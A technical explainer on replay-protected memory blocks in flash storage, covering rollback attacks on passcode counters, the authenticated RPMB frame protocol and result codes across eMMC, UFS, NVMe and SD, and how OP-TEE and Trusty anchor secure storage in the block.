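# Replay-protected memory blocks in eMMC, UFS and NVMe storage

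## Rollback attacks and what a replay-protected memory block does

A replay-protected memory block (RPMB) is a small area inside a flash storage device, such as the chip that holds a phone's files. The device accepts a write to this area only when the sender proves that it has a secret key and includes the current value of a counter that never goes down. Makers of phones and embedded systems use the block to guard against rollback, the replacement of stored state with an older copy that was once valid. The processors in these products usually have no rewritable permanent memory of their own, so they rely on an outside chip to store any changing record that must survive a power cut. It is harder to say whether the same arrangement could stop the owner of an AI accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, that does most of the computation for AI models) from rolling back its usage log.

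### Why encryption does not stop a rollback

A phone may lock permanently after too many wrong passcodes and store the number of attempts left in its flash memory. The phone encrypts this record and attaches an HMAC, a keyed checksum that only holders of a secret key can compute. A thief who opens the phone can therefore neither read the record nor forge one that allows more attempts. But the thief can copy the whole flash chip while three attempts are left, use two of them, and then write the copy back to restore all three. The old record still decrypts correctly and its checksum matches, because the phone itself encrypted the record and computed the HMAC.

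An HMAC shows that a key holder wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the phone later wrote another one. Adding a serial number to the record does not solve this on its own, because the serial number in an older copy is just as authentic, and a processor that has just powered up has nothing to compare it with. The phone still has no guarantee of freshness, the property that the state read back is the latest one written.

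The same attack is possible on cloud servers. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a malicious server that restarts a protected program and gives it an outdated but correctly encrypted state. The program can't rely on a hash (a short fingerprint) of its latest state kept inside the protected part of the processor, the paper explains, because that memory loses its contents at every restart, when the program needs the hash.

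Rollback attacks have worked on commercial phones and PCs. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, reset the passcode retry counter of an iPhone 5c by restoring earlier flash contents. Six months earlier, the director of the FBI had told reporters that the technique did not work. Skorobogatov estimated that trying every four-digit passcode would take about 40 hours, or about 20 with several copies of the chip prepared in advance, using parts that cost less than 100 dollars. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, wrote old flash images back to nine PCs. Seven detected the stale state, but two AMD desktops accepted it, which returned their count of failed login attempts to its earlier value.

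### A counter outside the processor

A device can detect a rollback by using a monotonic counter, a number that anyone with the right authority can raise but nobody can lower or reset. Suppose the counter is at 41 and the phone's record reads "attempts left: 3, number 41". After a wrong guess, the phone writes "attempts left: 2, number 42" and raises the counter to 42. If the thief then restores the earlier record, the phone finds 41 in the record and 42 in the counter, and rejects the copy. Brandenburger and colleagues cite earlier designs which showed that the trusted permanent storage needed for this purpose can be reduced to such a counter.

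Phone makers have to put the counter in a separate chip, although building it into the processor would be simplest. Hector Martin (2021), a Linux developer, explained why in the mailing-list thread *rpmb: add Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) subsystem*. The manufacturing processes for modern systems-on-chip (processors that combine most of a computer's functions on one die) are incompatible with erasable permanent memory. Designers can include fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. A fuse can record that a bootloader version is obsolete, but a chip has too few fuses to use one for every mistyped PIN.

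An attacker who controls the wires between the processor and the counter chip could record the reply "41" one day and replay it the next, along with the old record, and the two would match. To prevent this, the processor sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request. The counter chip includes the nonce in its reply and computes an HMAC over the reply with a key that both chips hold. The processor can then reject a recorded reply because it contains the wrong nonce. Writes need protection too, and the counter value makes each write message different from the last.

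On the processor's side, the shared key is guarded in most designs by a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that runs security code separately from the main operating system. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of key storage in Android apps, describes the common arrangement on phones, in which the main operating system and its programs run in the "normal world" and a second, smaller operating system runs in the "secure world". The TEE treats everything from the normal world as potentially hostile. It usually derives its own secrets from a hardware unique key (HUK), a secret fixed in one particular processor. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, can derive the RPMB key from the HUK and the storage chip's serial number, according to its documentation, *Secure storage*, so it need not store the key.

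### Where the block sits, and where it came from

The standards body JEDEC introduced the RPMB in version 4.4 of its MMC standard, which covers eMMC, the combined flash memory and controller common in phones and embedded boards. JEDEC announced the standard in April 2009 and described the block as a portion of memory secured by a hidden key, for copy protection and for protecting important programs or data (JEDEC, 2009). Slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2009) show two boot partitions and the RPMB alongside a much larger area for user data. All of these areas share one package and one controller.

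The block consists of a 32-byte authentication key, a 4-byte write counter and a data area. The owner can program the key only once, and nobody can read it back. *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC* (Prado) gives the size of the data area as a multiple of 128 KB, up to 16 MB. *Implement Android Tamper-Resistant Secure Storage and Secure it in Virtualization* (Zhu, 2018) gives about 4 MB as typical. Software cannot access the data area through ordinary disk reads and writes. It has to use four special commands, which program the key, read the counter, write data and read data.

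RPMBs were later added to UFS, which has replaced eMMC in many phones, and to NVMe, the usual interface for solid-state drives. Zhu notes that UFS 3.0 supports four separate RPMB areas with four different keys, and that NVMe also allows several. Not every NVMe drive has an RPMB, though. YanivN, a customer on Intel's support forum, had a drive that supported NVMe 1.2 but lacked one, and the support staff could find no information on any Intel solid-state drive that offered it. SD cards gained the block last, in version 9.0 of their specification, and the SD Association's *Boot, TCG and RPMB* (2022) lists it as optional there too. According to its page *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*, the association expects the block to be used mainly by manufacturers who match specific cards to specific products, because card and host must share a secret key.

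### Does the storage part matter?

In March 2021 Alex Bennée (2021) proposed a common interface to these blocks for the Linux kernel. In the discussion that followed, Linus Walleij (2021) quoted Martin's view that, in security terms, an RPMB is "strictly equivalent" to a simple counter that only goes up. Martin considered the ability to write data into it securely a red herring, because anyone who can keep the RPMB key secret can also use it to encrypt and authenticate data on any flash chip. Including the counter value in that data prevents it from being rolled back to an earlier version.

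As an illustration, Martin sketched a rollback-protected archive built from Git, the version-control program, and an RPMB whose data area stays empty. To save a change, the user commits it under a label one higher than the current counter value, signs it with a secret key, makes sure everything has reached the disk, and only then raises the counter. To read, the user fetches the counter value, looks up the version with that label and checks the signature. If an attacker restores a copy of the disk from before the latest change, it has no version whose label matches the counter. Martin warned readers not to deploy the design as it stood.

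At least one later system, *CRISP* (2024), treats the block in this way. This storage-protection layer for cloud programs uses an RPMB-based device as its model of a monotonic counter and ignores the block's other functions. The paper reports that the eMMC version lasts much longer and has lower latency than other off-the-shelf counters, including those in Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs, the security modules found in most PCs).

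The argument is right about what a careful design can guarantee, but it understates the value of the RPMB's storage when power fails, a problem Martin mentioned and set aside. A scheme with a separate counter takes two steps, and power can fail between them. If the device saves its record first, as in the Git example, and power fails before the counter moves from 42 to 43, the device resumes from record 42, but an authentic record numbered 43 remains on the flash. Once the device writes a different record 43 and raises the counter, two valid records carry the current number, and whoever controls the flash can choose between them. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that if the device raises the counter first, a crash before it saves the record leaves no record with the current number, and the processor cannot distinguish this accident from an attack. Designers can fix both problems, but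 the procedures get complicated. For small records, writing to the RPMB's own data area avoids the problem because the data and the count change in one operation. OP-TEE's file system relies on the eMMC specification's guarantee that a single-block write either completes or has no effect.

There are also more mundane reasons to store data in the RPMB rather than just a counter. With a counter alone, the data sits in ordinary flash, where an attacker or a careless user can delete it, and the processor can detect the loss but not undo it. Data inside the RPMB survives a factory reset, so Zhu recommends it for factory-installed keys. According to the documentation for Trusty, Google's secure-world operating system, a bootloader may also need data that the main operating system cannot erase, or may need data before that system has started (Android Open Source Project's *Secure storage service*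 offers separate interfaces for such cases). Space in the RPMB is limited, so larger stores usually keep only an anchor there, a small protected value against which the processor checks the bulk of the data elsewhere.

### What the block does not do

The RPMB does not keep its contents confidential. Although the SD Association's white paper calls it "secured hidden memory", anyone who can send a read command to an eMMC chip can read what the block holds. Prado demonstrated this on a small Linux board by writing a line of text with the key and reading it back without the key. The key lets the reader confirm that the reply is genuine and current, but software that needs confidentiality has to encrypt the data before writing it. *Keyless Entry* (Fukami and Buurke, 2024) therefore calls the block unsuitable for confidential information, and stresses that its integrity lasts only as long as the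 key stays secret.

The block also does not enforce any rules about what its contents mean. Walleij had suggested that it would help against PIN guessing even without further protection. He described a robot that typed codes into a phone while a probe cut the flash chip's write signal after each one, so that the phone never recorded the failure. With an RPMB, the phone could refuse the next attempt until the counter had gone up. Martin replied that only software imposes that refusal. The storage device does not check PINs or block reads, and an attacker who can run modified software on the phone can remove the limit, or extract whatever the phone uses to check PINs and guess on another machine.

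Secure boot is therefore a precondition. Under secure boot, each stage of start-up verifies the next before running it, so the processor runs only software that its maker or owner has approved. Martin also listed as requirements a safe place for the key and a reason not to use a TPM, which already provides counters. That leaves phones and embedded boards, where most RPMBs are used. Even there, the block cannot guarantee that reads and writes will succeed. In Trusty's design, the normal world can make them fail, though it cannot alter the data, so the processor still needs a policy for what to do when the block does not respond.

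### Main uses

Within those limits, the most common use is to enforce a minimum software version. An attacker who breaks into an Android phone may try to reinstall an older release with known holes, so the bootloader compares each release with a stored minimum, the rollback index, and refuses anything lower. U-Boot, a widely used bootloader, can keep these indexes in the RPMB through OP-TEE, along with a flag that records whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, as its guide *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes. The flag matters because a locked device must refuse to start when verification fails, while Android Open Source Project's *AVB resource manager* lets an unlocked one start anyway. The other large use is storing failed-password counts. Recent Android versions allow no further guesses after 20 wrong ones, but a thief who could restore an earlier count could keep guessing. Android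 Open Source Project's *Gatekeeper*, which covers the component that checks lock-screen passwords, requires it to write the failure count before it checks the password, so that a thief can't avoid the count by disabling the storage chip after a guess. Some phones also raise a counter in the RPMB whenever they wipe themselves and use its value to derive the encryption key. Fukami and Buurke explain that a full copy of the flash from before the wipe then no longer decrypts.

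## The authenticated read and write protocol

All of these uses depend on one protocol, in which the processor and the storage device exchange fixed-format messages called frames. The HMAC lets the receiver detect frames an attacker has altered, and the write counter and nonce help detect replayed ones. The reply confirming a write contains no nonce, so it proves less than a reply to a read does.

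### The 512-byte frame

Requests to an eMMC chip and its replies use the same 512-byte layout, and the sender fills unused fields with zeros. *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023), an application note from the embedded processor maker NXP, gives the position of each field. Byte 511 comes first and byte 0 last.

| Field | Size in bytes | Position | Inside the HMAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 196 | 511–316 | No |
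| HMAC (or the key, when programming it) | 32 | 315–284 | No |
| Data | 256 | 283–28 | Yes |
| Nonce | 16 | 27–12 | Yes |
| Write counter | 4 | 11–8 | Yes |
| Address | 2 | 7–6 | Yes |
| Block count | 2 | 5–4 | Yes |
| Result | 2 | 3–2 | Yes |
| Request or response type | 2 | 1–0 | Yes |

The HMAC covers the last 284 bytes of the frame, from the data field to the message type. QNX's *DCMD_MMCSD_RPMB_RW_FRAME*, a reference page for an embedded operating system, gives the same total as a sum: 256 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2. The HMAC does not cover the filler, the HMAC field itself, or the start bit, end bit and error-detecting code that the eMMC bus adds to each frame. The covered bytes include every field that gives the frame its meaning, so an attacker cannot redirect a genuine write to another address or pass off the reply to one kind of request as the reply to another. After either change,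 the HMAC would no longer match.

The two-byte address field also limits the replay-protected memory block to 16 MB, the maximum Prado gives for eMMC, because it can address only 65,536 blocks of 256 bytes each.

A request that needs several frames has only one HMAC. The sender computes it over the 284-byte parts of all the frames in order and puts it in the last one. NXP works through a write of two blocks, the first filled with the byte AA and the second with BB, at address 0010h with the counter at 12345678h (the "h" marks hexadecimal numbers). Both frames carry the same counter value, the same address and a block count of two. The first has zeros in its HMAC field, and the HMAC in the second covers 568 bytes. Nobody without the key can drop one of the blocks or swap them. (Elsewhere the note attributes the checksum to the AES encryption standard. That is a mistake, since its own account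 of the calculation specifies HMAC with SHA-256.)

### What each reply proves

Revision 2.0e of the NVMe *Base Specification* (NVM Express, 2024) describes the exchange message by message. eMMC and UFS use the same numbers for the basic operations. The processor sends a request and then collects a reply. For key programming and writes, it must first ask for the result with a request of type 0005h.

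| Operation | Request | Reply | Nonce in reply? | HMAC in reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program the key | 0001h, then 0005h | 0100h | No | No |
| Read the counter | 0002h | 0200h | Yes | Yes |
| Write data | 0003h, then 0005h | 0300h | No | Yes |
| Read data | 0004h | 0400h | Yes | Yes |

On an eMMC chip, the usual multiple-block write and read commands carry these frames. The processor first switches the chip to its RPMB partition, and the chip then treats what it receives as RPMB messages.

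**Programming the key.** The processor puts the 32-byte key in the field that otherwise holds the HMAC and sends it unencrypted. The reply contains a result code, but in NVM Express's layout its nonce and HMAC fields are all zeros, so anyone with access to the wires could have forged it. It therefore does not prove that the device stored the correct key. The processor can check this by reading the counter afterwards, because only a holder of the same key can compute a valid HMAC over a fresh nonce. NXP recommends attempting a read before programming the key, which should fail with the error "key not yet programmed" if the block is working. Anyone who sees the programming frame learns the key, so NVM Express advises makers to program it in a secure environment such as the factory.

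The request to read the counter contains a nonce and no HMAC, so anyone can send it. The reply contains a copy of the nonce, the current counter value and an HMAC. If the nonce matches and the HMAC is valid, a holder of the key produced the reply after the processor chose the nonce, and the counter had that value at some moment during the exchange. The reply does not show what the data area holds. It also does not identify the device, because the processor could not distinguish between replies from two devices with the same key.

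Software sometimes skips these checks. The Go library documented on pkg.go.dev lets the caller choose whether to authenticate a counter read. Skipping authentication is risky even when the processor only needs the number for its next write. If the counter is at 41 and an attacker reports 50, the processor signs a write containing 50. The device refuses that frame at first but would accept it once the counter reached 50, so the attacker has obtained a valid write to use at a time of their choosing.

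**Writing data.** The request contains the data, the address, the block count, the current counter value and an HMAC over all of them. Its nonce field is zero. According to NVM Express, the device makes four checks in a fixed order:

1. Has the write counter reached its maximum?
2. Is the address valid?
3. Does the HMAC match the one that the device computes with its own copy of the key?
4. Does the counter value in the request equal the device's own?

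The device writes the data and raises the counter by one only if the request passes every check. Anyone can cause an address error, because the device checks the address before the HMAC. A counter error means that the HMAC was valid, so someone with the key created that frame at some point.

An NVMe drive reports that the write command completed even if it rejected the write. The processor therefore has to send a result request, which has no nonce or HMAC, and read the reply. The reply contains the result code, the address, the incremented counter value and an HMAC. For a successful write, it proves that a device with the key accepted some write to that address and that this write raised the counter to that value. If the processor checks the counter, it can reject an old reply that shows 40 when the new one should show 42.

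The device's reply to a write does not contain a nonce or the data, so the processor cannot determine from it when the device produced the reply or which data it wrote. If the processor has signed two different writes with the same counter value, the reply could confirm either one, and attackers can use this to mislead the processor about which write took effect.

A read request contains a nonce, an address and the number of blocks. The reply returns the data with a copy of the nonce, the address, a result code and an HMAC. A valid reply proves that the device held this data at this address during the exchange, a guarantee of freshness that ordinary flash cannot provide. It does not prove that the processor's latest attempted write succeeded. In the NVMe layout, the counter field of this reply is zero, so to tie the data to a counter value, software must read the counter separately or store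 the value inside the data.

All of these guarantees depend on checks by the processor. NVM Express says that the host (the computer the storage is attached to) is responsible for verifying the HMAC on a read. The sample routine for receiving replies in NXP's note rejects a reply of the wrong type, but if the result code reports an error, it only prints a message and still returns "success". It does not check the nonce or the HMAC. A developer who builds on it has to make those checks elsewhere.

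### A worked example

Suppose a phone keeps its count of remaining passcode attempts at address 0010h of an eMMC chip's RPMB. One attempt has failed, so the record reads "attempts left: 2", and the write counter is at 41. The owner then enters the right passcode, and the phone needs to set the record back to 3.

The phone reads the counter with a fresh nonce and gets 41 with a valid HMAC. It then builds a write frame of type 0003h with the address 0010h, a block count of 1, the counter value 00000029h (decimal 41) and the data "attempts left: 3". It computes the HMAC over 284 bytes of the frame and sends the frame. The storage chip confirms that the counter has not run out, the address exists, the HMAC matches and the counter value in the frame equals its own. It stores the data and raises the counter to 42. When the phone requests the result, the chip returns code 0000h, the counter value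 0000002Ah (decimal 42) and an HMAC.

A thief who has tapped the wires now has a copy of that write frame, which would restore all three attempts after a wrong guess if the chip accepted it again. When the thief resends it, the address is still valid, and so is the HMAC because the frame is unchanged. But the frame contains 41 and the chip's counter is at 42, so the chip writes nothing and returns 0003h, the code for a counter failure. Waiting does not help because the counter never decreases. If the thief changes the 41 in the frame to 42, the HMAC no longer matches and the chip returns 0002h, an authentication failure.

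The thief can attack the read instead. Suppose the phone reads the record while it contains "attempts left: 3", using a nonce that begins with 5A, and the thief records the reply. The thief then makes a wrong guess, and the phone writes "attempts left: 2", which brings the counter to 43. The thief restarts the phone, which reads the record again with a new nonce that begins with C3. The thief blocks the chip's real reply and plays back the recording. The recording's HMAC is valid, but the phone rejects it because it contains the old nonce. If the thief replaced the old nonce with the new one, the HMAC would no longer match.

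The nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. Anyone can send a read request with any nonce, because read requests need no key. If the phone used 1, 2, 3 and so on as its nonces, the thief could collect the chip's replies to the next thousand nonces while the record still held 3, then return each reply when the phone sent the matching nonce. Each would contain the right nonce and a genuine HMAC. A phone whose random number generator started from the same state at every boot would have the same weakness. A random 16-byte nonce has 2^128 possible values, far too many to collect replies for in advance.

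### Result codes and interrupted writes

The two codes in the example belong to a short list. The copy of U-Boot's RPMB code in the source repository of the machine emulator QEMU uses the same names for codes 1 to 7 as the NVMe specification.

| Code | Meaning | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| 00h | Success | |
| 01h | General failure | Any error not listed below |
| 02h | Authentication failure | Wrong key or altered frame |
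| 03h | Counter failure | Replayed or out-of-date write |
| 04h | Address failure | Address outside the block |
| 05h | Write failure | Device could not store the data, counter or result |
| 06h | Read failure | Device could not read the data, counter or result |
| 07h | Key not yet programmed | New device |

NVMe adds code 08h for an invalid configuration block, a set of protection settings that the host can change only through the RPMB. In every version of the list, an attacker can forge a reply containing any code, so the processor should trust the code only after checking the HMAC.

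A counter failure can occur without an attack. If two programs each sign a write with the counter value 41, the device accepts the first to arrive and refuses the other. If power fails after the device has stored the data but before the processor has received the result, the processor repeats the write after restarting and gets a counter failure for data that is already stored. Code 05h is also ambiguous, because it covers a failure to write the data, the counter or the result. After either error, the processor can read the counter and the data again, each with a fresh nonce, to find out what the device has stored.

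That recovery is simplest when a write cannot stop halfway. The eMMC standard guarantees this for single-block writes, and OP-TEE relies on that guarantee. After a power cut during such a write, the device has either the old data with the counter at 41 or the new data with the counter at 42. If the processor signed only one frame with the number 41, it can determine which happened through an authenticated read of the counter. Larger writes depend on what the chip supports. OP-TEE's client code, published by Trusted Firmware, gets two values from the chip's registers, the size of the RPMB and the "reliable write sector count", which limits how much the chip will write in one protected operation. A record that exceeds the limit needs several writes, each with its own counter value, and software has to plan for a power cut between them.

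### When the counter reaches its maximum

The write counter has 32 bits. It starts at zero when the device leaves production and can reach FFFFFFFFh, or 4,294,967,295. It increases by one for each accepted write request, even if the request carries several blocks. Prado describes the eMMC counter as stopping at the maximum, and NVM Express requires the same of NVMe drives. If the counter restarted from zero, each write frame that an attacker had recorded would become valid again when the counter reached the value in that frame.

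Once the write counter expires, the device permanently refuses all writes to the data area, though the data stays readable. No command resets the counter or replaces the key. For a refused write, NVM Express specifies the result code 0085h, which combines 05h for a write failure with a separate flag, 80h, for an expired counter. Given this layout, a successful read from an expired block should return 0080h, so software that treats every nonzero code as a failure would reject valid reads. The specification is slightly inconsistent, since it gives 0005h, without the flag, for a write to the configuration block after that block's separate counter has expired.

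Few products will exhaust the write counter. At one write per second it lasts about 136 years, and at ten per second it lasts 13 to 14 years. At a hundred per second it runs out in about 16 months, so a designer who wants to record frequent events has to group them into fewer writes. An attacker without the key cannot use up the counter directly, because refused writes do not raise it. But an attacker who controls the main operating system may be able to use it up through the TEE, if the TEE performs every write that the operating system requests. Limiting the rate of these requests would prevent this.

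### Differences among eMMC, UFS, NVMe and SD

The principle is the same in all four kinds of storage, but the messages are not interchangeable.

| Storage | Message format | Separate areas | How messages travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMMC | 512-byte frame with 256 bytes of data | One area, one key | Multiple-block write and read commands |
| UFS before 4.0 | 512-byte frame with 256 bytes of data | Several regions, each with its own key | Security Protocol commands, with a separate request for results |
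| UFS 4.0, Advanced RPMB | New frame with an extra header, 4 KB size | Several regions, each with its own key | One command and its response |
| NVMe | 256 bytes plus data in units of 512 bytes | Up to seven targets, each with its own key | Security Send and Security Receive commands |
| SD cards | Same as NVMe when the card uses the NVMe protocol | Called a unit or target | SD interface, or NVMe over PCIe on SD Express cards |

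UFS originally kept the eMMC frame. UFS also has separately keyed regions, so a phone maker can let two pieces of security software share a chip without either being able to write to the other's region. According to *UFS 15*, a Chinese blog post that quotes the standard, a single write can carry several 256-byte blocks, up to a limit that each device reports in the field bRPMB_ReadWriteSize.

UFS 4.0 introduced Advanced RPMB to reduce the number of messages. *Maximizing UFS 4.0 Authentication with Advanced RPMB* (2022), an article from Synopsys, which sells tools for testing chip designs, compares the two ways of programming a key. Under the older scheme, the host sends the key, requests the result and then fetches it. With Advanced RPMB, the host puts the RPMB fields in an extra header attached to the command, and the device puts the result in the header of its response. This makes the exchange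 faster but not necessarily safer, because an attacker on the wires can tamper with the response under either scheme. The protection still depends on which fields the HMAC covers.

These changes caused some disagreement among Linux developers working on a common interface to RPMBs in 2024. Avri, one of the participants, argued that UFS had diverged so far from eMMC that the proposed interface should cover eMMC alone. The listed differences in UFS 4.0 included the new frame and extra header, a size of 4 KB instead of 512 bytes, nine operations instead of seven, and the removal of the atomicity requirement for the command sequence. That requirement had kept the steps of one RPMB operation together, and is separate from the guarantee that a power cut cannot leave a write half done. Winkler (2024), in *[PATCH v3 1/3] rpmb* replied that an earlier version of the code had already dealt with the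 differences for simple data storage. Winkler saw little value in supporting only eMMC when UFS and NVMe had become the leading technologies.

NVMe made more changes to the layout. Its frame begins with a 256-byte header, followed by data in units of 512 bytes, so the smallest write is twice as large as on eMMC. Addresses and block counts take four bytes each instead of two, and Winkler points out that the byte order also differs. A drive can have up to seven RPMB targets of between 128 KiB and 32 MiB, each with its own key, counter and data area. A one-byte header field identifies the target, and the HMAC covers it along with the other meaningful header fields and the data. An attacker therefore could not redirect a write from one target to another, even if a manufacturer gave both the same key.

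NVMe drives receive these frames through Security Send and return them through Security Receive, two general commands that also carry other security protocols. Requests to different targets can overlap, but NVM Express advises the host to wait for each command to finish before sending the next if the order matters. The first target also has a configuration block, which the host reads and writes with two further request types, bringing the total to seven. The host can use this block to lock the partitions that hold boot code and to control whether other software may make parts of the drive read-only. Once the host has enabled boot partition protection, it cannot disable that protection.

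According to the SD Association, an SD card can also require RPMB authentication before anyone uses its permanent write protection, or updates or erases its boot code. SD Express cards follow the NVMe rules when the host uses their PCIe connection. The SD specification also defines a way to reach the block through the older SD interface.

### Is an RPMB standard equipment on NVMe drives?

The NVMe specification lets manufacturers decide whether to support RPMB. Each drive reports how many RPMB targets it supports, in a field that revision 2.0e marks as optional, with zero meaning none. AMP's *NVMe 2.4 Released* gives August 4, 2026 as the release date of the current, updated specifications. Techstrong IT's *NVM Express Updates NVMe Standards for AI Virtualization and Security* lists preparation for post-quantum security among the update's aims. RPMB needs this less than many other security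 features because quantum computers mainly threaten public-key cryptography, and RPMB uses a shared 256-bit key. Revision 2.0e allows only HMAC with SHA-256 for authentication but reserves seven values for other methods.

Large buyers could make RPMBs common by demanding them, but there is little sign of that in their shared requirements. Version 2.5 of the *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023) sets out what Meta, Microsoft, Google, Dell and HPE expect of a data-centre drive. The companies ask for secure boot, signed proof of the drive's identity and firmware, and many optional NVMe commands, but their lists of administrative commands, optional NVMe features and configuration profiles do not include an RPMB. *OCP Storage Project Update* (Stenfort, 2025) listed version 2.7 as coming soon.

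The same requirements include Security Send and Security Receive for drives that support the Trusted Computing Group's encryption standards. Many data-centre drives should therefore support the commands that carry RPMB messages, though they may not have an RPMB. Stenfort and colleagues also require vendors to document any optional NVMe feature that the specification does not mention, so a drive's documentation should list any RPMB it has.

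A server's existing drives may not have a replay-protected memory block. Administrators can check a drive with the tool described in Arch Linux's *nvme-rpmb*. Its "info" command prints the number of targets and their sizes, or reports that the drive has none. The tool can also program a key, but doing so out of curiosity permanently makes that target unavailable to any other software that might need it.

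## How OP-TEE and other trusted environments use the block

Almost every guarantee of the protocol depends on checks by the processor, and on phones and embedded boards the TEE usually performs them. OP-TEE's source code is public, so anyone can read how it does this. By default, OP-TEE stores data in ordinary encrypted files, and it can keep a 32-byte hash in the RPMB that reveals any rollback of them. A trusted application, which is a program that runs inside the TEE, can instead store small files in the RPMB itself.

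### One write, from application to chip

Suppose a trusted application counts wrong passcodes and needs to save a new count in the RPMB. It calls the write function of a standard interface from GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes TEE specifications. As OP-TEE's documentation describes, the call passes into OP-TEE's kernel. The RPMB file system there encrypts the new data, places it in a write frame with the current value of the write counter and computes the HMAC. OP-TEE reads the write counter from the chip when it starts and keeps its own copy from then on.

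OP-TEE cannot deliver the frame itself, because it has no driver for the storage chip. Linux keeps its own files on the same chip, so a driver in the secure world would have to share the hardware with the Linux driver. OP-TEE instead copies the frame into memory that both worlds can access, and the normal world delivers it. In the original design, the Linux driver for OP-TEE passes the frame to tee-supplicant, an ordinary Linux background program. Tee-supplicant passes it back to the kernel through the interface for MMC devices, and the kernel sends it to the chip. The reply returns by the same route, and OP-TEE checks its HMAC.

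An attacker who controls Linux therefore handles every frame. The attacker can drop, repeat or delay frames, and can return an error that the chip never sent, but cannot create a valid write or reply without the key. The chip rejects a repeated write because its counter value is out of date, and OP-TEE rejects an old read reply because its nonce doesn't match. Delaying a signed write is more useful, because the chip will still accept it later if no other write has raised the counter. The attacker can also block OP-TEE's access to its storage by delivering no frames.

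Android's Trusty divides the work in much the same way. In source code from the Android Open Source Project (2016), the normal-world program that carries Trusty's frames does not have the RPMB key, so a fault in it could make storage fail but could not expose the key. The program ignores the HMAC, nonce and counter, and checks only that the lengths are consistent and that each part is a multiple of 512 bytes. For a write, it can combine three steps (sending the signed frame, requesting the result and fetching the reply) into one call to the Linux kernel. It returns at most 4,096 bytes at a time, or eight frames, which hold 2,048 bytes of data.

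### Files inside the block

OP-TEE's RPMB file system has three parts. The first 128 bytes describe the partition. A file table starts at byte 512 and grows upwards as applications add files, while the file contents start at the far end of the RPMB and grow downwards. Each table entry holds a file's name, size, starting address and encrypted key. OP-TEE does not encrypt the table, and anyone who can send a read command can read an RPMB, so an attacker can learn which files exist and how large they are.

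The table also protects files against power cuts. OP-TEE overwrites data in place only if the change fits within the chip's reliable write limit. For a larger change, or if the file has to grow, it writes a complete new copy into free space and updates the file's table entry last. Until that update, the entry points to the old copy, so an interruption leaves the old file intact. The RPMB therefore needs room for both copies during such a change.

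Three layers of keys protect the contents. OP-TEE derives a storage key for the whole device from the HUK, and from that a key for each application:

- device storage key = HMAC(HUK, chip ID followed by a fixed text)
- application key = HMAC(device storage key, the application's identifier)

Each file also has its own random 128-bit key, which OP-TEE encrypts with the application key and stores in the file table. One application's key therefore cannot decrypt another's files, and a file copied to a second device is unreadable there because the HUK differs. However, some chip vendors keep the method for reading the HUK confidential. OP-TEE then falls back on a constant key, which gives no protection against decryption or copying to other devices.

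OP-TEE encrypts each 256-byte block separately, so it can change one block without touching the rest. The starting value for the encryption depends only on the file's key and the block's number, so writing the same data to the same block under the same file key produces the same encrypted result. An observer could tell that a passcode count had returned to an earlier value, though not what the value was. The encryption does not detect tampering, but it doesn't need to, because the chip's HMAC covers every read.

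### A 32-byte anchor for the ordinary files

The RPMB is too small to hold everything that trusted applications store, and OP-TEE uses the Linux file system by default. Each object becomes a numbered file in the folder /data/tee, and a directory file named dirf.db lists them all. Tee-supplicant reads and writes these files on OP-TEE's behalf, but it handles only encrypted data.

OP-TEE arranges each file as a hash tree so that it can detect changes. The code from Linaro (2017), a company that develops software for Arm processors, pairs every data block with a node. Each node contains a tag that reveals any change to its block. It also contains a hash that covers the node's other fields and the hashes of up to two nodes below it. Changing a block therefore changes the hash of its node and of every node above it, up to the top node, or root. Anyone who knows the correct root hash can verify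 the entire file.

However, a complete old copy of a file also has a consistent tree, and Linaro (2017) notes in the code's header file that the tree provides no rollback protection. Each file contains a version counter, which OP-TEE uses to choose the newer of two stored versions. But the counter is stored in the same file as the data, so an attacker who restores an old copy of the file also restores its old counter.

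OP-TEE solves this by putting the correct root hash somewhere the attacker cannot restore. The directory lists the root hash of every file and is itself a hash tree. OP-TEE stores the directory's own root hash in the RPMB, in a small file called dirfile.db.hash. When an application changes a file, code from Linaro (2015) carries out these steps in order:

1. It writes the file's new blocks and hashes to the flash.
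2. It enters the file's new root hash in the directory.
3. It writes the updated directory to the flash.
4. It writes the directory's new root hash to the RPMB.

The anchor is 32 bytes long however many files the store holds. This saves space but does not reduce the number of writes, since every completed change to a file still requires at least one authenticated write to the RPMB.

### Rolling back the whole store

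Suppose the passcode file reads "attempts left: 3". The directory's root hash is H1, and the RPMB also holds H1. A thief copies the whole /data/tee folder and then makes two wrong guesses. Each guess changes the passcode file and therefore the directory's root hash, which becomes H2 and then H3. The file now reads "attempts left: 1" and the RPMB holds H3.

The thief writes Monday's folder back and restarts the phone. Every file in it decrypts correctly, and the hashes are consistent. OP-TEE then reads the anchor from the RPMB with a fresh nonce and gets H3. It compares H3 with the two versions of the root in Monday's directory, which are H1 and the one before it. Neither matches, so OP-TEE reports a corrupt object and refuses to open the store.

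Partial restorations also fail. If the thief restores only the passcode file, the current directory matches H3 but lists a different root hash for that file. If the thief writes H3 into the hash field of Monday's directory, the first comparison succeeds, but OP-TEE then recalculates every hash in the tree and finds that the root does not match its contents.

According to Carriere, in *core*, OP-TEE used to respond to a deleted directory by creating an empty one. Only a later access failed, when the new directory did not match the anchor. In the older code from Linaro, creating a file stores the current directory's hash in the RPMB, so a trusted application that found no passcode count and created a new one would apparently have made the reset permanent. Carriere changed OP-TEE to report tampering as soon as it finds an anchor in the RPMB but no directory in the flash.

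### When power fails between the two updates

Steps 3 and 4 change different places, and power can fail between them. OP-TEE can recover from this because it keeps two versions of every header, node and data block. It always writes new data over the older one, so the last state the RPMB confirmed remains on the flash until the next one is complete.

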